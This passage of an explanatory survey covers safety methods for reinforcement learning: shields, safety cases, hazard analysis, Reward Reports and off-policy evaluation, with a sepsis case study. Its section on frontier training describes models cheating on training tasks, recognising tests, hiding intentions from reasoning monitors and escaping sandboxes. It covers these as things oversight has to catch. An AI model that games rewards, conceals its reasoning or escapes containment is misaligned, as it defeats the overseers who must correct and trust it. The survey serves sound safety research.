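Critics object that safety layers are overcautious, and this is true of the layer built for wet roads and the strictest shields in Snake. A shield that blocked any turn with more than a 1% risk kept the snake away from apples near its opponent, which gave the opponent time to finish first. Training rewards were slightly better with a limit of 50%. Better information can reduce the problem. The Snake shield recalculated the risks once the opponent had committed to a turn, and could then permit turns that had looked dangerous before. Some caution will remain wherever the model's predictions are uncertain, but it seems worth the lost performance when the harm is a crash.

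A policy can also come to rely on its safety layer. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues trained deep-learning versions of their player with and without a shield, then ran each finished policy for 1,000 games with the shield on and 1,000 with it off. In two versions, the learner also received a penalty of 100 for each action the shield blocked.

| Training | Wins with the shield off | Wins with the shield on |
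|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Shield with penalties, 1% risk limit | 776 | 919 |
| Shield with penalties, 50% risk limit | 741 | 925 |

The policy trained without the shield performed best once the shield was off. Penalties narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers respond that the shield should stay on during use, and with it on, the four policies performed almost equally well. That answers the objection only if the shield is reliable. If it fails, the operator should hand control to a backup rather than let the policy continue alone.

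The objection that many harms can't be captured in a formal rule is harder to answer. Nobody can write a rule for a patient's long-term health, or for the interests of someone scrolling through videos, that is as exact as the driving rule "the gap must exceed the stopping distance". A safety layer can prevent some serious errors by enforcing partial rules, such as a maximum dose or a daily cap on prompts. But a treatment plan can respect every dose limit and still be the wrong treatment.

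Some safety rules can be learned from experience. Marzari, Marchesini and Farinelli (2023), in *Online Safety Property Collection and Refinement for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, collect rules during training because writing them in advance requires detailed knowledge of the task. This works for a robot, which registers a collision at a definite time and place. It would work badly for harm that builds up over months, because no single action can be identified as the start of the danger.

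### When the policy is still learning

A safety layer is more useful when the policy is still learning, because exploration includes actions that nobody has tested. Sherifi recommends run-time checks for any controller that learns in flight. The constrained learning methods in the previous section need some breaches before they can estimate the cost of an action, whereas a layer with an accurate model can prevent the first breach. This works only if the learning procedure cannot change the layer.

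The layer also complicates the training data. Suppose the car is 10 m from the obstacle, the policy proposes to hold its speed, and the layer brakes instead, stopping the car safely. If the log gives "hold speed" as the action taken, training will raise the estimated value of holding speed because a safe stop followed it. The log should therefore record braking as the action taken and keep the policy's proposal in a separate field.

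Recording the right action still leaves a gap in the data, because the learner never observes the result of holding speed. Its value estimate for holding speed is therefore a guess, as it was for the slow fans in the offline example. The penalties in the Snake experiment were meant to fill this gap. A developer who uses such penalties should log them as artificial, so that nobody later mistakes them for real outcomes.

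Some developers may prefer to treat the layer as part of the car. Recording the proposed action is then consistent, because "hold speed" means "ask to hold speed". But a policy trained on these records suits only a car with that exact layer, and any change to the layer alters the meaning of the old records. Storing both the proposed and executed actions lets developers use either approach. The log also needs the probability of the executed action after the layer's correction. If the policy would brake 10% of the time and the layer turns every other choice into braking, the log should record the probability of braking as 100%.

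Training can also push a policy towards the layer's limits. If the reward favours speed and the layer prevents every crash, the learner loses nothing by driving up to the point where the layer intervenes. Similarly, when the reward in Snake encouraged risky play, policies trained with a shield concentrated on cutting off the other snake instead of collecting apples. A car that spends most of its time at the limit is likely to be there when the road turns wet, so a layer around a learner needs a wider margin than one around a policy that rarely approaches the limit.

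## The case for requiring a documented safety argument

Offline learning, constrained learning and safety layers all depend on assumptions about the place where the system will run, such as how hard a car can brake there. A developer can apply any of these methods correctly and still release a dangerous system if one of those assumptions is false.

Safety engineers at the University of York conclude that no algorithm makes a system safe by itself. They want the developer to state what could go wrong in a particular use, what limits the system has to meet, what evidence shows that it meets them, and which doubts remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the result, called a safety case, as a structured argument, open to challenge, that a system is safe enough for a given setting. Regulators may already demand much of the same material, but a developer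 can supply documents without drawing a conclusion from them. For example, a test log might show that a vehicle arrived in 602 of 1,000 trials. In a safety case, the developer also has to explain why those trials resemble real missions and why 602 is enough.

### Six stages and a delivery vehicle

The York group earlier published AMLAS, a procedure for building safety cases for machine learning systems such as image classifiers. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) adapt it to RL as AMLAS-RL in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*. They argue that safe-learning algorithms help but leave much of a system's development uncovered, from the choice of requirements to the checks after installation.

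Their example is a simulated two-wheeled vehicle that carries goods to a destination. It has 48 distance readings, controls the speed of each wheel, and starts with 250 units of energy, of which it uses one per step. Eight unsafe zones could damage the goods, and hitting the single obstacle ends the mission. AMLAS-RL takes the vehicle through six stages, each of which ends with a written argument and the evidence for it:

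1. In scoping, the team describes the vehicle and its surroundings, studies the hazards and sets safety requirements.
2. Engineers then put the requirements into terms they can train and test against. For a classifier, that might mean a maximum rate of missed objects. This vehicle's requirements need no translation because they already describe how it should behave.
3. For a classifier, the next job would be to assemble a dataset. An RL policy generates much of its own data, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and verification instead. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers can't see it while they work.
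4. The developers design the reward, train the policy and run the internal tests.
5. The verification team carries out its own plan, looking for failures with measures other than the reward.
6. Finally, engineers test the policy as part of the complete system and log its errors, including the sequence of actions that led to each one.

If a stage exposes a problem, the team goes back to an earlier one. The simulator has to meet standards that AMLAS applies to datasets. It must reproduce the vehicle's movements accurately, cover the places where the vehicle will operate, and produce sensor readings like the real ones. The training plan must also return the policy to difficult situations often enough.

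The vehicle has three requirements:

- It reaches the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions.
- It spends no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones, because the hazard study found a substantial risk to the goods from about that point.
- It hits the obstacle in at most 10% of missions, because retrieving a damaged vehicle puts workers at risk.

The developers trained the policy for 500 attempts with randomly placed objects, rewarding progress towards the goal and penalising collisions and time in unsafe zones. They then ran 1,000 random trials. The verification team ran another 500 random trials and 250 in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also built a simplified probability model of the vehicle from 5,000 more trials and analysed it with PRISM, a program that calculates how often such a model reaches a given outcome.

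| | Internal test | Verification, random starts | Verification, starts near the obstacle | Probability model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Reached the goal (minimum 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle (maximum 10%) | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues interpreted the random trials and the model as showing compliance. But from the runs that started near the obstacle, they concluded that the vehicle could not meet the first two requirements there. They recommended returning to stage 3, so the vehicle never reached stage 6. The separate verification team was worthwhile because the policy had passed the developers' own tests.

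### What the test results support

The pass itself was premature, because 602 successes in 1,000 trials don't establish that the true success rate meets the 60% minimum. The 95% interval for that rate runs from about 57% to 63%, and a vehicle with a true rate of 59% would score 602 or better in about 23% of such tests. Even 5,000 direct trials with 60.4% successes would give an interval from 59.0% to 61.8%.

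If the observed rate stayed at 60.2%, the team would need about 230,000 trials to raise the lower end of the interval to 60%. Improving the policy would be more practical, because a score of 63% in 1,000 trials would be enough. The team should fix the number of trials in advance, because if it kept testing until the score looked good, the interval would no longer have its stated confidence level.

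The unfavorable results also need caution. The interval around 57.6% in 250 trials runs from about 51% to 64%, so those trials don't prove that the vehicle misses the minimum near the obstacle. For random starts, based on the internal test, the true collision rate is probably between about 6% and 9%, under the 10% maximum. Near the obstacle, the interval runs from about 5% to 12%, so it is unclear whether the collision rate there is under the maximum.

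The team measured the wrong thing for the unsafe zones. The requirement limits the time in each mission to 20 steps, but the table gives averages. With the reported average of 15.94, the share of missions over the limit could be anything from zero to about three-quarters. For example, if 80% of missions spent 5 steps in unsafe zones and 20% spent 60, the average would be 16. The average of 23.48 near the obstacle is more informative because it shows that some missions exceeded 20 steps.

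The team should have counted the missions that exceeded the limit. No number of trials can show that a breach never happens, so the requirement also needs to state a tolerable breach rate. If that rate were 1 mission in 100, about 300 trials without a breach would support it with 95% confidence, as would 1,000 trials with no more than four breaches.

The requirements themselves may also be inadequate. In the internal test, 60% of missions arrived and 8% crashed, so about 32% must have ended with an empty battery. The 60% minimum permits this. AMLAS assumes the requirements it receives are correct and leaves their justification to the safety case for the whole system, so a team could follow all six stages correctly and still certify a vehicle that runs out of battery on about a third of its missions.

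The published example contains errors that matter in a safety argument. As written, the reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The formulas for the probability model swap the labels for arrival and collision, so they require at least 60% of missions to end in a crash. The collision figure of 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, which isn't a whole number. These are probably misprints, because the results fit the intended versions. But an auditor with only the written argument couldn't tell whether they were, so there is good reason to require the code and raw logs as well.

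### Looking for hazards in the trained policy

The hazard study for the vehicle took place before anyone had trained a policy, and a trained policy can fail in ways that nobody listed. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts a well-known form of hazard analysis to this problem. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every part works as designed. Analysts diagram who or what controls each part of a system, then consider how each command could cause harm if it is missing, given when it isn't needed, given too early or too late, or stopped too soon or continued too long.

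A conventional drone has separate modules for navigation and obstacle avoidance, so analysts can trace each command to its source. A neural network offers no such parts. RL-STPA makes three changes:

- It divides the *mission* into phases and tests the whole policy in each.
- It adds disturbances such as sensor noise, slow motors and wind over a range of strengths, to find where the policy starts to fail.
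- It turns the failures into changes to the reward or the training conditions, after which the analysis starts again.

The case study was a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Senczyszyn and colleagues divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and reported results for obstacle avoidance, with 20 flights under each condition:

| Wind | Flights past a tree that succeeded |
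|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

A cluster of three trees in still air reduced the success rate to 90%. Most failures involved swerving too little or too much. The analysis gave the developers specific problems to fix, which an overall success rate in calm weather would not have revealed. They added training at each wind strength and a penalty for flying too close to obstacles, but left the results of the retraining for a later paper. The study therefore shows that the method can find weaknesses, but not yet that it can fix them.

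Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the drone was safe to deploy in winds up to 4.5 m/s around obstacles like those in its training. That goes beyond their evidence. With 20 successes in 20 flights, the true failure rate could still be about 14%, and with one failure in 20 it could be about 22%. Even in still air, the drone broke the minimum separation of 0.25 metres that the analysis had listed as a safety constraint. Those flights still counted as successes because the drone didn't hit the tree.

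The researchers acknowledge that the method can miss rare failures, relies on experts to choose the phases and inherits any errors in the simulator. It can also require many flights. For example, five levels each of sensor noise, sensor delay, motor lag, wind and fog make 3,125 combinations, and 20 flights in each would take 62,500 flights.

### Recording what the system is for

Hazard analysis usually takes the system's goal as given, but Gilbert and colleagues start with the goal in their white paper on Reward Reports. They argue that the distinctive risks of RL come from how designers specify the task, including what the system observes, how far ahead it plans and what earns reward. An auditor can often judge a classifier by its outputs, whereas a recommender that maximises viewing time may do exactly what its designers specified and cause harm because of that specification.

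The remedy in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) is a public document that the designers keep revising. It has six sections, and the right-hand column below gives invented entries for a chiller plant.

| Section | What the designers record | Possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, and when this reward applies | The building's owner, from May |
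| Optimisation intent | The goal, why learning suits it, what the reward measures and what people monitor separately | Energy in the reward, clinic temperature monitored separately |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can contest decisions | Clinic staff can order a return to the old rules |
| Implementation | The reward formula, the data, how often the system retrains, and what the model leaves out | Daily retraining, no reading for dirt in the pipes |
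| Evaluation | Tests before release, how far they predict real use, and the standards to meet | Checks by cooling experts, reliable only in mild weather |
| System maintenance | When to revise the document, and a log of changes | Every season, and whenever the clinic gets too hot |

Designers revise a Reward Report on a schedule they have to justify, and also after certain events, such as a safety measure crossing a threshold or a group using its right to demand an audit. The log records what changed and why. A model card, the usual summary sheet for a trained model, instead describes the model at one point in time. Gilbert, Lambert and their co-authors want revisions for fixed policies too, since a chatbot whose weights never change can still alter how people write and search.

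The main example is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and planned to improve using feedback from users. The questions for its designers included how often the model would retrain, which outputs would make them take it offline, and who could veto its public operation. Answering these questions in advance is useful, but the examples only illustrate the format and don't test whether it prevents harm.

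A Reward Report also sets no standard that a system must meet, so designers could complete every section honestly for a system that nobody should release. A safety case must conclude that the system is acceptable, but developers can follow the York procedure without examining what level is acceptable, as happened with the 60% minimum. The two documents would work better together, with the people who depend on the deliveries able to object to that figure before training starts.

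### When the policy changes

An argument about a system goes out of date when the system or its surroundings change. How much of it a developer has to redo depends on the change. If AMLAS-RL's stages depend on each other as Imrie and colleagues describe, the consequences for the delivery vehicle would be roughly these:

| Change | What the team has to revisit |
|---|---|
| New policy, with the same reward and surroundings | Test and verification results |
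| New reward | Those results, the reasons for the design, and the search for reward hacking |
| New sensors, or a different floor surface | The description of the system, the simulator, all three plans and every result |
| More fragile goods | The safety requirements and everything after them |

A fixed policy avoids the first two rows until its owner replaces it. The other two can apply to it at any time.

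The first row applies to a policy that learns in use every time the policy updates. Bragg and Habli argued in *What Is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (2018) that assurance methods designed for predictable software are inadequate for this. According to Imrie and colleagues, Bragg and Habli proposed a safety argument that the developer keeps up to date while the system runs. Its main claims are that the system changes its own configuration safely, moves to a safe state when something fails, and is continuously monitored.

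Claims like these can remain valid after an update because they don't depend on what any one version has learned. The chiller controller described earlier already had some of the evidence: expert tests for each new model, exact checks on commands and a fallback to the old rules. An argument built on those three safeguards would still hold after retraining, but it would be weaker than one about a single thoroughly tested policy because it would provide less evidence of how the next version will behave within the limits. Someone would also have to check that the expert tests still suit the plant after it gets a new chiller.

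Imrie and colleagues present Bragg and Habli's argument as high-level theory and their own six-stage procedure as the practical alternative. But the policy in their worked example stops learning before release, so nobody has yet shown that the procedure works for a system that updates every week.

### Safety cases for training frontier models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, have begun to borrow the idea. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy. Covering development matters for RL because these models learn by taking actions, such as running code and using software tools, inside an isolated environment called a sandbox. If the isolation fails, a training run can do damage outside the sandbox.

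On 28 September 2026, after a series of security incidents with its agents, OpenAI published guidelines for frontier reinforcement learning (RL) runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any such run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

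The technical part covers three kinds of protection. First, developers reduce bad behaviour at its source by repairing training tasks that reward cheating and tracking whether the model recognises that it is being tested. They also hide the model's written reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. A model rewarded for acceptable-looking reasoning could learn to conceal its intentions, and monitors would lose a useful warning. Second, developers contain the model by attacking their own sandboxes to find gaps and keeping records that nobody can alter. Third, they monitor the model for misbehaviour during the run.

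The procedural part resembles the York approach more closely. As 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, someone who did not write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. The developer also needs a plan for pausing every affected run if a new finding, such as a security flaw, invalidates the argument. After a serious incident, the company publishes its conclusions.

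So under the guidelines, the argument can expire during training, as Bragg and Habli wanted for systems that keep learning. The guidelines don't cover deployment inside or outside the company. By its own account in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI had introduced safety cases, among other processes, by 18 November, and a model needed a safety review to move from one stage to the next.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the full list of guidelines a good one to aspire to, but doubted that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He was uneasy about listing risks, presumably because a list leaves out whatever nobody thought of. He also wanted a blocked or abandoned attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident.

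Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects more broadly to a scheme in which a company must convince outside auditors that a model is safe before deploying it, and must halt development if it can't. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let progress continue, and would approve dangerous models.

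The delivery vehicle shows why the objection is serious. Its safety case relied on numerical limits, a simulator that matched the task, and trials that represented real missions, yet the evidence still fell short. A general-purpose model has no comparable list of situations to simulate. If it can recognise a test, even a very large number of clean trials may be poor evidence of how it behaves outside tests. OpenAI takes that possibility seriously enough to track it under its guidelines.

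Developers still have reason to write safety cases. If nobody can make a convincing case for a dangerous model, a strict reviewer would refuse every such model, which is a useful result. Westover worries that reviewers won't be strict. The vetoes in OpenAI's guidelines don't remove that worry, because the people who hold them work for a company that falls behind competitors whenever it pauses. Auditors with access to the evidence would help more if they could also stop a run.

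Westover also objects that blocking deployments acts too late and does nothing about the theft of a model before release. Requiring developers to make a safety case before training would at least allow earlier intervention. For now, he would prefer direct limits on AI research, such as a ban on using models less than six months old in that research, while researchers develop a proper science of risk assessment.

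On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI separately proposed industry-wide limits on capability. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the limits would rise only after developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards, and the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Shared thresholds would reduce the commercial disadvantage of pausing, which would ease some of the pressure on reviewers. But someone would still have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, and Westover's main objection is that nobody yet has a sound method for doing so.

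## Whether recorded data can show that a new policy is safe

Anyone who wants to fix a policy before release needs evidence about it by then. Where there is no trusted simulator, as in a hospital, the obvious source is the records of past decisions, which off-policy evaluation uses to estimate how well a new policy would do. Critics object that these records show only what followed other decisions, and that no calculation can recover outcomes nobody saw, which is true of many records but not all.

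### Reweighting the records

Let $H$ be one complete history of situations and actions, $R(H)$ its return, $\pi_\beta$ the behaviour policy and $\pi$ the new policy. The new policy's value is its average return over the histories it would produce. Multiplying and dividing by the old policy's probabilities leaves that value unchanged:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_H P_\pi(H)\,R(H) = \sum_H P_{\pi_\beta}(H)\,\frac{P_\pi(H)}{P_{\pi_\beta}(H)}\,R(H)$$

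The last sum is an average over histories that the *old* policy produces, and the records are a sample of those. The probability of a history combines the policy's choices with the responses of the surroundings. The responses follow the same rules whichever policy chooses, so they cancel:

$$w(H) = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_\beta(a_t|s_t)}$$

Importance sampling multiplies each recorded return by its weight $w$ and takes the average. It needs no model of the patient or the machine. But the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action the new one would take, and the analyst must know or estimate that chance.

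Suppose each record contains ten decisions, and the old system made each one by flipping a coin to choose between actions A and B. The new policy always picks A. Any record containing a B gets a weight of 0. A record with ten A's gets a weight of $2^{10}$ = 1,024, but only about 1 record in 1,024 has ten A's, so 10,000 records include about ten useful ones.

If ten records match and eight of them end in success, the estimated success rate is 1,024 × 8 / 10,000, or 82%. If 13 match and 11 succeed, the estimate is 113%, which is impossible. Weighted importance sampling avoids this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of records, which gives 80% and 85%. It is biased in small samples, but the bias shrinks as records accumulate. Both methods still rely on only about ten matching records, and eight successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from 44% to 97%.

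Showing that the new policy is safe takes even more data. Even if all ten matching records were free of serious failures, the policy could still fail about a quarter of the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, as calculated earlier, and finding that many matches would take about 31 million records.

The effective sample size expresses how much evidence the weighted records contain:

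$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

It equals the number of records when all weights are equal, and shrinks as a few records come to dominate. In the coin-flip example it depends heavily on how far the new policy departs from the old one:

| Chance that the new policy picks A at each step | Effective sample from 10,000 records |
|---|---|
| 50% (same as the old policy) | 10,000 |
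| 60% | about 6,760 |
| 80% | about 460 |
| 100% | about 10 |

Longer histories make this much harder. With 20 decisions per record instead of ten, 10,000 records would probably contain no example of a policy that always picks A.

### Filling the gaps with a model

A fitted model can use records that importance sampling discards. The analyst trains a model of how the environment responds to each action, then runs the new policy in it. Fitted Q-evaluation learns the new policy's Q-function directly from the records, without a simulation. In the coin-flip example, about 5,000 of the 10,000 records contain A at any given step, so both methods have plenty of data. However, both assume that the recorded state includes everything that affects what happens next, and that their predictions are accurate where data are sparse.

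A doubly robust estimate starts from the fitted model and uses importance sampling to correct its errors:

$$\hat V_t = \hat V_{\text{model}}(s_t) + \rho_t\left(r_t + \gamma \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right)$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at one step. In an example with 100 records of a single decision, A was chosen in 50. The model predicts that A succeeds 70% of the time, but A succeeded in 80% of those 50 records. Each of these records has a weight of 2, so the correction is 50 × 2 × 0.1 / 100, or 10 percentage points, and the estimate rises to 80%. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the recorded probabilities are right. But if A had not been chosen in any record, the correction would be zero, and the estimate would depend entirely on the model's prediction.

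### A test that can refuse a release

In 2015 Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh used importance sampling to test whether a new policy should be released. The developer sets a minimum performance and a tolerated error rate $\delta$. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) defines an algorithm as safe if the chance that it proposes a policy below the minimum is at most $\delta$. The minimum is usually the value of the current policy, which stays in service unless the lower confidence bound on a new policy's value is higher.

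*Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (2018) describes three ways to calculate the bound. A concentration inequality makes the fewest assumptions. A t-test or a bootstrap (which resamples the records many times) needs far less data but can be inaccurate when a few records have very large weights. Policies that pass only the t-test are therefore called "semi-safe".

To see when the test has enough data, suppose that success in the coin-flip example rises evenly from 40% for records with no A's to 80% for records with ten. The old policy then succeeds 60% of the time. With 10,000 records and a 95% t-test, typical results would be:

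| New policy | True success rate | Typical lower bound | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A 80% of the time | 72% | 65% | Release |
| Always picks A | 80% | 33% | Keep the old policy |

The better policy fails the test because the records contain too little information about it. Approving it would typically take about 55,000 records with the t-test and about 39 million with Hoeffding's inequality, the simplest concentration inequality. Sharper inequalities require fewer records than Hoeffding's.

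A developer could first release the policy that picks A 80% of the time, then use its records to evaluate the policy that always picks A. About 11% of the new records would consist entirely of A's, so another 10,000 records would include over 1,000 matches. This works only if the released policy keeps making some random choices, because records from a policy that always does the same thing in the same situation can't show whether the next improvement is safe.

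Doubly robust estimates can justify larger changes to a policy. In a simulated task where a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports much larger improvements with these estimates than with importance sampling, which couldn't justify switching to policies very different from the old one.

The bound covers only the average return, so a developer would also have to run the same test on a safety cost. Even then, a harm that occurs once in 1,000 histories will usually be absent from an effective sample of 460. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. If 20 candidates are no better than the old policy and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The developer should therefore choose a candidate on one set of records and test it on another.

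### How well the methods rank policies

Researchers can check these methods in simulators, where they can run each policy and see its true value. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) was an early broad comparison, but it covered only cases where the old policy had some chance of taking every action the new one could take. Fu, Norouzi and colleagues dropped that condition in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021). For each task, they gave each method a set of records and between 10 and 96 policies to evaluate, then ran every policy at least 1,000 times to find its true value.

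In the easier half of the benchmark, the records came from learners that had explored widely, and the candidate policies had been trained on those same records. The rank correlation between estimated and true values was 0.69, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. In the harder half, which included human demonstrations and policies that had not been trained on the records, the correlation was 0.25. No method was close to perfect on any measure, and none performed reliably when the dataset changed.

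On some tasks, a fitted model gave nearly every policy the same value, so a developer could at least see that the estimate was uninformative. Fitted Q-evaluation sometimes badly overestimated the value of poor policies, which could lead a developer to release one. Importance sampling did worse than both methods in the easier half but ranked policies better than fitted Q-evaluation in the harder half.

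Even a perfect ranking selects an unsafe policy if all five candidates are unsafe. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that a developer may need an absolute estimate, as well as a ranking, to judge how dangerous a release would be.

Developers also use these estimates to choose an algorithm, its settings and when to stop training. Fu and colleagues found that the best choice varied greatly between tasks, which makes it hard to choose without live trials. The evaluation methods also have settings to choose. The researchers tuned one method's settings against true policy values on a simple cart task, but a hospital has no such values. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) addresses this problem, which is still being researched.

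These benchmarks are old, and newer methods may rank policies better. But better methods can't add outcomes that the records lack.

### Treating sepsis from old records

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Doctors treat the resulting low blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but disagree about the right balance. The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, learned from hospital records to recommend treatment. Its developers evaluated it by weighted importance sampling. *Artificial intelligence in health care* describes the system as a proof of concept.

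In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) showed that an evaluation of a new policy from recorded data can rest on very little evidence. The group, which included the AI Clinician's lead author, Matthieu Komorowski, used the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients to train and test a policy similar to the AI Clinician's, keeping a fifth of the patients for testing. Every four hours, the policy chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

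| Patients in the test set | Number | Average stay, in four-hour intervals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3,855 | 13 |
| Treated throughout as doctors most commonly treat such patients | 167 | 6 |
| Treated throughout as the learned policy recommends | 25 | 3.7 |

The last two rows are averages over repeated random splits. Gottesman and colleagues call the 25 an effective sample size, but they count every patient with a weight above zero. The formula given earlier usually gives a smaller number and never a larger one. These patients also had unusually short stays, so their records provide little evidence about long and complicated illnesses.

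Under one estimator, a policy of never treating anyone scored higher than every other policy, including the doctors' own. The only patients whose recorded treatment matched that policy had received neither fluids nor vasopressors, mostly because they weren't very ill. The fitted model overestimated the learned policy, giving it a value of about 70 on a scale where the doctors scored 30 and a score of about 50 would mean that no patient died.

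The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm selected an approach that clinicians had almost never tried. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) describes a 2019 critique that raised a similar concern about the AI Clinician's method.

The AI Clinician's developers answered their critics in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They said that nothing indicated their policy favoured the least sick patients, and that the records provide little evidence about which was right when the policy and the doctors disagree. Gottesman and colleagues' results don't prove that the AI Clinician's own evaluation was biased, but the developers conceded much of the critics' case with their second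 point, because a new policy is useful mainly where it disagrees with current practice.

*Optimizing Medical Treatment for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (2020) evaluated a successor with three estimators and had to limit each patient's weight to between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{10}$, a range so wide that one patient can outweigh all the others. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) avoids statistical off-policy evaluation on the grounds that it may fail to tell obviously good sepsis policies from obviously bad ones. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) retrained the AI Clinician and got a score similar to the original, which shows that the calculation is repeatable but not that it is correct.

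Gottesman and colleagues recommend evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do, checking the weights, and having clinicians inspect the policy and the data it uses. The coin-flip example supports the first two. The third is needed to address a problem that more data cannot fix.

### When the records leave out the reason for a decision

Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill and half mildly ill. Doctors can see the difference but don't record it. Severe patients die 60% of the time and mild patients 20%, and a drug changes neither rate. Doctors give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones.

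Among treated patients, 52% die, and among untreated patients, 28%. In the records, doctors seem to treat half of their patients at random, so importance sampling predicts 52% mortality if everyone gets the drug and 28% if nobody does. True mortality is 40% under either policy. More records would only make the wrong estimates more precise, and a fitted model or a doubly robust estimate would have the same error.

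Severity is a hidden confounder here, an unrecorded factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. If the hospital recorded it, reweighting within each group would give the correct 40%. Statistics alone can't show that a dataset includes every confounder, so analysts have to ask the people who made the decisions what information they used.

Records therefore differ greatly in what they can support:

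| Who made the recorded decisions | Did they try the alternatives? | Do the records include every reason for a choice? |
|---|---|---|
| An app that randomises with known probabilities | Yes, in every situation | Yes |
| Hand-written rules in a chiller plant | Rarely | Yes, if the log holds all the inputs |
| Doctors | Often, but rarely for the sickest patients | Seldom |

The critics' objection is weakest for the first row. The dental-care app described earlier is a good example. It treats each decision almost separately, so analysts don't have to multiply 140 weights together. For the chiller rules, most weights would be zero or undefined, and for doctors the weights may be wrong.

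### The vasopressin study

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2025) is the most prominent recent attempt to learn from doctors' records. Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may later add a second one, vasopressin. The study's policy decides every hour whether to start vasopressin, a yes-or-no choice that is much easier to evaluate than 25 dose combinations.

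The team trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. In the data from those 227 hospitals, 87% of patients would have received vasopressin under the policy, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors. Vasopressin would have been started at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 µg/kg/min instead of 0.37.

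The policy's estimated reward under weighted importance sampling was 31 points higher than the doctors' on the study's scale (95% interval 15 to 52). In the Californian test group alone, the interval was −48 to 129. In a separate analysis of the outside data, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the policy (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91).

The sample is large, but of the 2,362 patients for whom the policy recommended vasopressin and doctors gave it, only 14% received it in the recommended hour. If the policy allows only one choice each hour, the other 86% have a weight of zero over their whole stay.

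Confounding is a bigger concern. The data didn't include where the infection was or when doctors brought its source under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians that uses the study as its example, add antibiotics and test results to the list of missing factors. Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong a hidden confounder would have to be with an E-value:

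$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR - 1)}$$

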